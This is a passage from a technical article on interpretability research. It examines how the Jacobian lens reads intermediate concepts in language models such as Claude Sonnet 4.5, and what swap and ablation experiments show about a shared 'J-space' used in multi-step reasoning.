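The tuned lens would suggest that the model reached the answer before it identified the planet. Liu and colleagues reported this kind of pattern for four-hop questions, using a different method, and a reading method can evidently produce it by itself. The other two lenses also show smaller differences in timing. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares them on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, while with the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

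It may seem odd that derivatives and a trained predictor should differ so much, because both give a linear approximation of the layers above. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein to show when they coincide. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, and the output $f$ is a function of the activation $h$ alone, then

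$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The left side is the averaged Jacobian and the right side is the slope of the best linear fit, so measuring derivatives and fitting a predictor would give the same matrix. The result also partly justifies applying $J_\ell$ to a whole activation, even though a derivative strictly describes only small changes.

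Neither condition holds in a transformer. Activations are not Gaussian, and the output also depends on what the model has stored at other positions. Call that context $c$. Even if $h$ and $c$ were jointly Gaussian, the fitted slope would be

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(c,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The second term attributes effects of the context to the activation whenever the two tend to occur together. A derivative with respect to $h$ leaves this term out because it holds $c$ fixed. This probably explains part of why the tuned lens skips ahead. The tuned lens is also trained to predict only the next token, whereas the Jacobian lens averages effects on later positions as well.

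### Measured performance

For a systematic comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known, single-token intermediate that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. The sets cover multi-hop questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. They chose one position in each prompt and checked how high the intermediate ranked there at any layer.

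The Jacobian lens recovered more intermediates than the other methods on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was large on four of them but modest on associations and multi-hop questions. On multi-hop questions, which matter most here, the older and simpler logit lens therefore captures much of the same content, at least in later layers, and earlier findings that relied on it keep much of their value. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, because it favours the next token, which in those sets is a full stop or a line break at the chosen position.

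Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the model relies on each lens's direction for the intermediate concept by removing that direction from the residual stream. On the multi-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. The Jacobian lens therefore seems to come closer to the directions the model computes with, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the concept its direction captures.

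The Jacobian lens does much worse at predicting the next token. The tuned lens is best at this at every depth, as its training would suggest, and even the logit lens is better than the Jacobian lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this weakness as an advantage, because a good prediction of the output can hide the steps that lead to it.

This helps to explain an apparent failure on older models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on GPT-2 small and medium, which have 124 and 355 million parameters. The Jacobian lens was worse at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the small model and in 22 of 23 in the medium one, which agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' own measurements. It was also worse at anticipating the tokens one to five places ahead. This result is harder to dismiss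 because the lens is designed to capture effects on later tokens. But the main comparison used at most 150 texts, and the test did not look for unstated intermediates, so it provides little evidence about multi-step reasoning. The results are still a reason to be careful about assuming that the lens works equally well on small models.

The number of texts is probably not the main problem, because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough for the lens to beat both alternatives on Sonnet 4.5. Which positions enter the average may matter more. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives, and many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a near neighbour. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate was among the top ten tokens. Keeping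 only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count over six tasks from 18.7 to 22.1, but barely changed the count on multi-hop questions, which went from 16.6 to 16.4. The multi-hop count fell to 13.3 when they kept only each position's effects on itself, and was 16.8 when they removed those effects. For these questions, the useful part of the average seems to come from an activation's effects on later positions. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished, and their count rises when a concept is visible in more places, whether or not the model uses it there.

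### What a reading can miss

The lens has no entry for a concept whose name takes more than one token, so an intermediate concept may seem to be missing only because its name is too long. For example, "prompt injection" appears in a reading as two separate words, and "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot".

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would naturally come. They averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages to get $\mu_w$, and calculated the direction that best separates them from the endings for other words:

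$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. On 126 multi-hop questions whose intermediates had one to four tokens, the template lens did about equally well at every length, while the Jacobian lens found far fewer of the longer intermediates. However, like the tuned lens, the template lens is a fitted predictor and sometimes shows the answer too early.

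The lens also does not show how concepts are related. For example, a model might be asked whether Mount Fuji is in a larger country than Mount Etna. "Japan" and "Italy" could both appear in the reading, but the list would not show which country the model had assigned to which mountain. If the model stores such links in the shared representation, the lens misses them, and the J-space is an incomplete description of that representation. If it stores them elsewhere, reasoning that depends on them does not pass through the J-space alone.

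Gurnee and colleagues report that some readings make no sense at some positions and layers, even in the middle of the network, where most readings are interpretable. They did not measure how often this happens, and they can't tell whether the cause is noise in the average, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise.

### The quiet early layers

In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens returns little that a person can interpret. Perhaps these layers contain nothing the model could express in words, because they are still computing the input's meaning, or perhaps they contain such content in a form that the lens can't read.

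There are good reasons to doubt what the lens shows in early layers. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the error of the linear approximation grows with distance from the output. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens vectors in early layers occupy only a small part of the available dimensions, which makes words harder to tell apart.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes the rules for passing derivatives backwards through the network, to limit the build-up of errors. It reports clearer readings from early layers and finds some relevant concepts that the Jacobian lens misses. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the method leaves the model's forward computation unchanged, so it reads the same activations, and it uses the same vocabulary. But the modified rules no longer measure the exact effect of a small change. A clearer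 reading also still needs an intervention to confirm it.

One experiment suggests that the model itself also changes at this depth. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with blends of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. Without using the lens, they measured where the activation for each blend lay between the activations for the two unblended countries. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, where the lens readings also become coherent, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

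This does not show that the early layers are empty. With unblended inputs, the lens began to pick up the country after only a few layers, well before layer 38. But the sentence named the country, so the model did not have to infer it as it would in a two-hop question. Liu and colleagues' Patchscopes readings of Llama 3, which are more relevant to inferred intermediates, place the first intermediate of a two-hop question about 14% of the way up the network on average, though this is possibly too early. If the figure is roughly right and Claude models behave similarly, the model may often finish the first step of a two-hop question before the Jacobian lens can read the result.

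## Does changing an intermediate concept change the answer?

After using a lens to find a direction for "Japan", a researcher can remove that direction from an activation, or replace it with the direction for "Italy", and let the forward pass continue. If the model was using the "Japan" direction, removing it should make "Tokyo" less likely. Replacing it is a stricter test, because many kinds of damage could stop the model from answering "Tokyo", but few would make it answer "Rome".

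### Removing the intermediate

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, used the logit lens to test the effect of removing the intermediate concept. They studied LLaMA-2-7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca-3B. In LLaMA-2, the intermediate's average score at the last token of a two-hop question peaked in an earlier layer than the answer's. They then edited that token's activation, one layer at a time, aiming to give the intermediate the lowest logit-lens score in the vocabulary and leave all other scores unchanged. They used the closest fit, because an activation has too few coordinates to meet this target exactly. In layers 15 to 20, the edit lowered the probability of the correct answer. The same edit aimed at random tokens had almost no effect in any layer.

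The random tokens make general damage an unlikely explanation. But the edit may have removed part of the answer along with the intermediate. "France" and "Paris" probably have overlapping directions, and a random token is unlikely to overlap much with either.

Li and colleagues also examined questions that the models got wrong even though they could answer each step separately. In 36% of the 200 examples they classified by type of error, LLaMA-2 gave the intermediate itself as the answer. For each failed question, they ran the second step by itself, with the intermediate named in the prompt, and copied the output of a single attention or MLP block from that run into the failed run. Copying the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 raised the probability of the correct answer most. These layers fall within the range where removing the intermediate did harm, so attention may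 deliver the intermediate to the last token there. It may also deliver an answer that the model has already worked out.

One further result suggests that the transplanted output carried the intermediate, at least in some cases. Li and colleagues changed the weights of such an attention block so that it would produce that output by itself. Before the edit, LLaMA-2 answered "France" when asked for the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. The creator was Edgar Allan Poe, and after an edit based on this one question the model correctly answered "United States of America". Its answer for the city where the creator died also changed, from "Paris" to "Baltimore, Maryland", which it could hardly have worked out from "United States" alone. On average, though, the edits raised the probability of the right answer to other questions about the same intermediate by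 only 127% in LLaMA-2, compared with 1,700% for the original question.

### The swap

Gurnee and colleagues replace the intermediate instead of removing it. For a source concept $s$ and a target concept $t$, they put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ and compute

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It gives the weights $c = (c_s, c_t)$ for which the weighted sum of the two vectors is closest to the activation $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps the two weights, and the formula adds the resulting change to $h$.

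Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, with $v_{\text{Japan}} = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_{\text{Italy}} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (4.6, 0.8, 2)$. The first two coordinates of $h$ are exactly 4 times "Japan" plus 1 times "Italy", and neither vector contributes to the third, so $c = (4, 1)$. Exchanging the weights gives $(1, 4)$, and the activation becomes

$$h' = 1\,(1, 0, 0) + 4\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (3.4, 3.2, 2).$$

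The pseudoinverse is needed because the "Italy" and "Japan" vectors overlap, as the vectors for two countries might. The inner product of $h$ with the "Italy" vector is 3.4, although $h$ contains only one unit of "Italy", and most of the 3.4 comes from "Japan".

One can also write the change as a single product:

$$h' - h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s) = 3 \times (-0.4, 0.8, 0) = (-1.2, 2.4, 0)$$

The size of the change therefore depends on how much larger the "Japan" weight is than the "Italy" weight. If the model represents "Japan" along a direction the lens missed, both weights are near zero and the swap changes almost nothing, so the answer stays "Tokyo" even if it depends entirely on "Japan". The swap also leaves the third coordinate at 2, and that part of the activation may hold another copy of "Japan".

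### From eight legs to six

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens readings of the middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed to "6".

The intermediate can be a plan rather than a fact. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote a line ending in "the coming fight". Swapping the planned "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light", which also changed a word before the rhyme. In another example, the model read a record of choices between A and B that ended in A, followed by a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Depending on the outcome, words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the lens readings. Swapping the contents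 of these readings between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He found the A/B example particularly compelling because he saw no good reason for the model to represent "repeat" or "switch" at that position unless a later step used it.

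Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps systematically on 50 two-hop questions, replacing the true intermediate with a concept picked at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the model's most likely output became the answer that follows from the new intermediate. Swaps succeeded on 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded less often in all three models. Sonnet's swaps may have failed on the other 30% of questions because the model took a shortcut that doesn't use the intermediate, or because the lens vector captured too little of the concept, but the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

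Long names don't explain those failures, because all 50 intermediates are single tokens, but they did cause failures on another set of 112 pairs. The Jacobian lens's success rate on that set fell sharply when the names had several tokens. The template lens, which has a direction for each whole word, had no such drop. For example, swapping its direction for "Tchaikovsky" with its direction for "Beethoven" changed Claude's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German".

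### An answer in disguise

The spider swap could succeed without any second step. If the lens vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" overlaps with the one for "6", exchanging the animals also adds some "6" to the activation, which would change the answer directly.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers, "8" for "6", and compared the effects of both swaps over different ranges of layers. If the animal swap worked only because the animal's representation also encoded the number, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. They measured 25 evenly spaced layers, so the gap is about four measurement steps, and coarse sampling is unlikely to explain it.

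Nanda considers a subtler version of the same objection. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might add a general direction for Frenchness to one for capital cities, and the sum might point to "Paris". The model would compute the two in parallel, without looking up the capital of France in a second step. Swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should then work about equally well in the same layers. In Sonnet's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely.

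Nanda and his collaborators replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, according to the review's opening summary, but his own results are less uniform. On some of the prompts he looked at, changing the intermediate concept and changing the answer were about equally effective. The model may therefore use parallel addition for some two-hop questions, perhaps those about closely associated pairs such as a country and its capital.

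### A sum in three steps

Arithmetic makes it easier to separate an intermediate from the answer, because the same number can lead to different results depending on where it enters the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. In the lens readings at the last token, 21 reached the top rank about 71% of the way up the network, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

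They checked this order without the lens. To change 21 to another value, they took the average activation over many prompts in which the first intermediate had that value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. Doing this around layer 71 changed the answer to the one the new value implies. Doing it at much earlier or much later layers had no effect. By the later layers, the model had presumably already used 21 to compute 42. The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers.

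The agreement between the two methods matters because the order in which items become readable can be a poor guide to what the model uses, as Liu and colleagues' experiments showed. Nanda says the agreement rules out many ways the lens result could be spurious. He also warns that the steps may be less sharply divided than they appear, since the measurements skip layers. Layers 71 and 79 are only two measurement steps apart.

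On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues then applied swaps to the same sum:

| Swap | Calculation that the swap implies | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 becomes the top prediction |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
| 7 for another number | 42 + another number | The implied answer becomes much more likely, but 49 stays on top |
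| 4 or 17 for another number | A different first addition | Almost none |

Swapping in the vector for 63 produced 70 in one case and 133 in the other. If that vector had contained a hidden answer, the result would have been the same both times, so later layers must have used 63 in a further calculation. This rules out a hidden answer only for this sum, and Gurnee and colleagues chose the swaps after mapping how the model solves it.

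The last row of the table gives a reason not to call the J-space a bottleneck for the whole calculation. The result of the first addition appears in the J-space and affects the answer from there, but changing the addition's inputs there has no effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model performs this addition outside the J-space.

### Splitting the intermediate in two

All of these swaps change the copy of the intermediate concept that the lens can detect. To test whether the model could also use another copy, Gurnee and colleagues needed a representation of the concept that did not come from the lens.

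They built a vector, which they call a probe, for each intermediate in a set of 90 two-hop questions. For China, for example, they would average the residual stream over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtract the average over all intermediates. Averaging over varied prompts should cancel out any particular clue or question and leave mainly the country.

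They then split each probe into a J-space component made of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, and a remainder. They exchanged one intermediate for another along each part separately:

| What they exchanged | Questions on which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two concepts' lens vectors, as before | 60% |
| The J-space components of the probes | 61% |
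| The remainders | 28% |
| The remainders, with the J-space strengths held fixed | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the information that distinguishes China from other countries, but the small J-space part has over twice as much effect on the answer.

The 61% result shows only that changing the J-space component is often enough to change the answer. The model might also hold another copy of the intermediate concept, which the J-space copy overrode here but which could have produced the right answer by itself.

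Changing the remainder is a test for this second route, but the 28% figure is ambiguous because a later layer might have copied the new country from the remainder into the J-space.

Holding the J-space strengths fixed prevents this. At every position and layer, Gurnee and colleagues kept the strengths of the tokens that made up the probe's J-space component, plus the token that names the concept, at their values from an unaltered run. The J-space then still indicated the original country while the remainder indicated the new one. This is the condition $A(s_J, r_I)$ from the definition of a route bottleneck, in which the answer should stay the same. The answer matched the new country in 6% of questions, or about five out of 90, so most of the 28% had depended on the J-space.

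For these questions, this is direct evidence that the intermediate affects the answer mainly through the J-space. It does not show that the same is true of the other 94%. The experiment counted only changes to the answer implied by the new intermediate, so the 94% may include questions on which the answer changed to something else. Even the J-space swap succeeded on only 61% of questions. Where neither part of the probe can redirect the answer, the probe may have missed the representation the model uses, and holding the J-space fixed then reveals little about how the intermediate affects the answer.

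The experiment may also have held fixed more than the intermediate. Nanda points out that a model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves basketball and Chicago before the text indicates which fact is needed. A probe for China could pick up "Beijing" in the same way, since a model may retrieve the capital whatever the question is. If "Beijing" was among the fixed tokens, the experiment would have kept both the intermediate and the answer from changing. Averaging over different questions should weaken such associations but may not remove them. Repeating the experiment without fixing any tokens related to the answer would show how much this matters.

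### One swap for several questions

A shared representation should work for more than one question about the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the representation of France with that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They made the same change for every question, and the model gave the answers for China.

The word "France" appears in these prompts, so there is no unstated intermediate and the test concerns only the common format. The test is still demanding in one respect, because "France" stays in the prompt throughout and the swap might not affect a component that takes the country directly from that word.

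The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and four items to exchange. Four items give 12 ordered pairs, so there were 192 trials. The new item's answer ranked first in 76 of them (40%). Countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials. The six failures involved at most six of the 12 country pairs, so at least half of the pairs succeeded on all four questions. Number words succeeded in none of their 48 trials, and months and animals together succeeded in 34 of 96.

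The country results are good evidence for a common format, but the overall rate is much weaker evidence that the model handles every kind of concept this way.

Another example from Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the format can be shared across languages. When they asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the lens readings along with the Chinese answer. Swapping the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". Nanda is more cautious about this result because words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar directions, so changing the English word may also change the Chinese one directly.

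### When a swap fails

In most of the failed reuse trials, the model still gave the correct answer for the original item, and the new item's answer often appeared further down its list of predictions. This suggests that the swap moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the test, subtracting twice as much of the old vector and adding twice as much of the new one, and successes rose from 76 to 101.

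Those 25 additional successes are weaker evidence about how the model normally works. In the three-dimensional example, a double-strength swap would change the weights from (4, 1) to (−2, 7). Instead of exchanging the two concepts, this makes the "Japan" weight negative and raises the "Italy" weight to almost twice the original "Japan" weight. If "Rome" appears only after a swap this strong, later components can respond to the "Italy" direction, but they may normally rely more on something else. Strong swaps can also change the activation too much. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an interactive tool for trying the method on open models, reports that this happens easily in smaller models, and that swaps in them worked better over fewer layers.

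Gurnee and colleagues found that they could predict a swap's success from how strongly the original item was present in the J-space beforehand, measured as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the item's lens vector. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest. Part of this relationship follows from the swap formula, because a weakly present item gives a small $c_s$ and therefore a small change. So most failures may show only that the J-space contained little of the original item, such as "June", to exchange, and they don't show that the model ignored it. Better evidence that the model bypasses the J-space comes from tasks where a concept is clearly readable but swapping it makes no difference, such as continuing a passage in its own language.

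Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure with number words. The model may calculate with small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a shared format that doesn't line up with the lens vectors for the number tokens. If the second explanation is right, the failure is a limitation of the lens and isn't evidence for or against the model having a shared store for numbers.

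The second explanation is plausible because the lens works only with single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also lists this limitation. Nanda gives the example of the number twenty-two, which many models split into separate digits. A model that works with this number probably has a direction for the whole number, but no single token corresponds to it. He also expects errors in the lens vectors to do more harm in interventions than in readings. A reader can still recognise a concept from a noisy list of words, but an intervention along an inaccurate vector changes only part of the concept and adds the error to the activation.

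However, the three-step sum shows that swapping lens vectors for numbers can work. Sonnet had to compute 21 and 42, and swapping either for 63 worked. Swapping 4 and 17, which the prompt supplied, had almost no effect. The number words in the reuse test were also in the prompt. Perhaps the model reads a written number directly from its token and puts mainly computed numbers into the J-space. This would fit the first explanation, but only for written numbers. The pattern isn't perfect, because swapping the written 7 had a partial effect and written country names were easy to swap. The sum also used numerals, while the reuse test used number words.

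A question whose unstated intermediate is a small number would help to explain the 48 failures. One example is "Which month's number equals the number of legs on an ant?", where the intermediate is six and the answer is June. If swapping "six" for "eight" changed the answer to August, the lens vectors for small numbers would be good enough, and the failures would more likely be due to the numbers being written in the prompt.

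## Which tasks fail when the shared contents are removed?

A model that has read a Spanish passage can name the language, answer questions that depend on it, or continue writing in Spanish. Global workspace theory predicts that only some of these uses depend on a shared store, because well-practised operations run in their own circuits and bypass it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports two tests of this prediction in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One changes a single item in the J-space and compares the effect across tasks, and the other removes the J-space's strongest contents and measures what the model can still do.

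### Naming a language and writing in it

Gurnee and colleagues took eight short passages whose language is obvious but never named. They asked the model to name the language, answer questions that depend on it, continue the passage, and judge whether the passage switches language partway through. In every task, they swapped the true language's lens vector with another language's at the tokens of the question.

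When the passage was in Spanish and the swap was to French, the model named the language as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, answers of this kind matched the swapped-in language on almost every trial. The model's continuations were largely unaffected. It kept writing fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

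Most failed swaps in the reuse test had a dull explanation, which was that the J-space contained little of the original item to exchange. That explanation doesn't work here, because "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about as often when the model was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language. *J-Space* concludes that the model seems to have at least two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only one of them. In the notation of the route test, with French in the shared representation $s$ and Spanish in everything else, $r$,

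$$A_{\text{name}}(s_F, r_S) = \text{French}, \qquad A_{\text{continue}}(s_F, r_S) = \text{Spanish}.$$

Whether the J-space is a route bottleneck for a piece of information can therefore depend on what the model is doing with it.

The naming result shows only that the J-space copy of the language overrides any other copy. Gurnee and colleagues have stronger evidence for a similar task, in which the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it. When they swapped two items along the J-space part of their representations, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping them along the part outside the J-space had this effect on 5% of trials, and on none when the relevant J-space strengths were held fixed.

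It is less clear whether continuing the passage in Spanish bypasses the J-space at every position or only at the swapped positions. The swap covered only the question, so the J-space at the passage's tokens still indicated Spanish, and the model could have retrieved the language from there through attention. It could have used the same tokens to name the language, but its answer followed the swap, so the two tasks do differ.

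The foreign-sentence test is even weaker. If the J-space contains both Spanish and French because both appear in the text, it still contains two different languages after the swap, so a component that detects mismatches would still detect one.

### Line length

Language models also keep track of how many characters a line contains, since this helps them predict where a text with a fixed line width will break. Gurnee and colleagues used this count in a similar comparison with eleven passages. They asked the model to continue each passage, to state the number of characters in a line, or to give only the first letter of that number. This time they applied the swap at every position, replacing each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

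| Task | Numbers in the lens readings | Output before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Lines break at the same place |
| State the count | At 20 positions | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | "F" becomes "S" |

The other passages showed the same pattern. The first-letter question is the closest of the three to multi-step reasoning, because the model has to work out a number and use it to find a letter without ever outputting the number. The swap's success also fits the earlier suggestion that computed numbers enter the J-space more readily than written ones, since the model had to compute the line length.

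The failed swap on line breaks adds little evidence because there was no number to exchange. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines at about the right column without a readable count, so it must have had the information in some other form. Rather than a count, a model could track how much room is left to decide whether the next word fits, and exchanging forties for sixties would not test for that.

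The same thing happens with grammar. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model what part of speech would come next in a passage, "adjective" or a related word appeared in the lens readings at three positions. When they asked only for the next word, no such word appeared at any position, although the model correctly predicted an adjective. This experiment did not include an intervention. A further experiment suggests that the model has two representations of such properties, which can change independently. Telling the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, or that a present-tense sentence was in the past, typically raised the property's name in the lens readings by several standard deviations. Gurnee and colleagues also built detectors for the properties and removed each detector's J-space component. The instruction changed these detectors' outputs by no more than about one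 standard deviation, while text that actually had the property changed them by three to six.

### Removing the ten strongest directions

Each of these experiments changes one concept chosen in advance. To see what the J-space does more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed its strongest contents, whatever they were. At each token position, in a band of layers, they found the ten most strongly active lens vectors and set the activation's projection onto each of them to zero. They exempted any token among the ten most likely outputs of an unaltered run. Without this exemption, the ablation could stop the model from giving an answer it had already worked out, and the experiment would measure damage to output instead of reasoning. They used light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation, which differ only in the range of layers.

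Heavy ablation brought accuracy close to zero on two-hop questions, which the intact model almost always answers correctly. On ordinary documents, ablation disturbed next-token prediction much less at most positions. This comparison may overstate how selective the ablation is, because many tokens in ordinary text, such as the end of a long word, are easy to predict from their neighbours, while a two-hop question is scored only on the one hard token.

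This procedure removes ten directions at each layer, fewer than the 25 or so that are typically active, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as deleting the J-space entirely by removing its most active contents. Lens readings also often contain several forms of one word, such as "big" and "bigger", so the ten directions may cover only a few concepts. If the model can still do a task after the removal, it could be using the directions that remain. However, the procedure repeats at every layer in the band, so a concept that remains at one layer may be among the ten strongest at the next.

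A failure is also hard to interpret because the ablation can remove more than the intermediate. For the question about the animal that spins webs, the ten directions might include "spider", but also "legs", which the model needs to recall the right fact about spiders. The exemption protects "8" if that is a likely output, but it may not protect "eight", and removing "eight" could also remove part of "8" if their lens vectors overlap. The near-zero score shows that two-hop answers depend on something in the removed contents, but the swaps are better evidence that they depend on the intermediate.

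### How much the random control removes

Removing ten directions at every position and in many layers might harm any model, whatever the directions represent. To control for this, Gurnee and colleagues removed random directions over the medium range of layers. They do not report matching the amount of activation removed in the two cases, and the amounts could be very different.

If $u$ is a random unit vector in a space of $d$ dimensions, its average share of the squared length of an activation $h$ is

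$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot h)^2\big]}{\lVert h \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{d}.$$

Ten random directions therefore remove a share of about $10/d$, which is 0.2% with 5,000 dimensions. The ten lens vectors should remove more because they are the ones that best match the activation at that position. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. If the ten lens vectors removed half of that, they would remove 25 times as much as the random directions. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that removing the same number of directions can remove very different amounts of the activation's variance.

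This kind of control can show that removing an arbitrary ten directions would not cause the same harm, but it cannot rule out that removing the same amount of activation from elsewhere would do as much. It also covers only the medium range, while the near-zero score on two-hop questions comes from the heavy range.

In a different experiment, Gurnee and colleagues did control for the size of the change. They asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed the ten strongest lens directions in layers 38 to 54. The narration became more mechanical and used less language about experience. Other changes of the same size, at the same layers and positions, left the amount of such language near normal, so the size of the change doesn't explain the effect. The same controls would be a natural addition to the reasoning tests.

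That experiment also suggests that ablation may cause general damage. It was limited to layers 38 to 54 because removing more directions, or removing them in later layers, tended to make the answers less coherent. In Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, the answers lost coherence before their character changed. When a stronger ablation spoils a summary or a poem, some of the loss may therefore be unrelated to reasoning.

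### Fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues tested the ablated model on fourteen tasks to find out which abilities depend on the J-space, and compared its results with those of intact Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | A label | Close to normal, even when heavy |
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable?) | A judgement | Close to normal, even when heavy |
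| MMLU (exam questions) | One of the listed options | Close to normal, even when heavy |
| Odd-one-out | One of the listed items | Close to normal, even when heavy |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | A phrase from the passage | Close to normal, even when heavy |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | A fact from memory | Well below intact Haiku |
| Two-hop questions | A fact from memory | Well below intact Haiku; near zero when heavy |
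| Analogies | The missing term | Well below intact Haiku |
| Caesar cipher (shifted letters) | The decoded text | Well below intact Haiku |
| Translation | A text | Well below intact Haiku |
| Summarisation | A text | Well below intact Haiku |
| Sonnet writing | A poem | Well below intact Haiku |
| GSM8K (school maths), answered directly | A number | Much less robust than with written steps |
| GSM8K, with written steps | The steps and a number | Much more robust than direct answers |

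After ablation, Sonnet stayed near its normal level on five tasks and fell well below Haiku on seven. If ablation had made Sonnet weaker overall, it would probably have resembled Haiku on most tasks. The results are therefore evidence of selective damage, but only for tasks on which Haiku does clearly worse than intact Sonnet. Sentiment may be so easy to classify that even a badly damaged model would do it well. MMLU is more informative because its questions are harder.

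The five tasks that survived also either include the answer in the prompt or have a short list of possible answers. The seven tasks that suffered mostly require the model to produce something it hasn't been shown. MMLU and TriviaQA, for instance, both test knowledge, but MMLU is multiple choice, and a model that has lost part of a fact may still recognise it among several options. Odd-one-out and analogy tasks both require the model to work out how words are related, but the answer to an odd-one-out question is already in the prompt.

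The exemption for likely outputs may add to this difference. Option letters and labels such as "positive" will usually be among the ten most likely tokens when the model is about to answer, so the ablation does not remove them. Researchers could separate the effect of a question's format from that of the kind of thinking it requires by adding answer options to the TriviaQA questions and removing them from the MMLU questions. If the scores swapped, the format would explain much of the pattern.

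### Writing the steps down

The two versions of GSM8K use the same problems, so differences in subject or difficulty can't explain why the model is more robust when it writes out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing puts intermediate results in the text, so the model has to hold fewer of them in the J-space.

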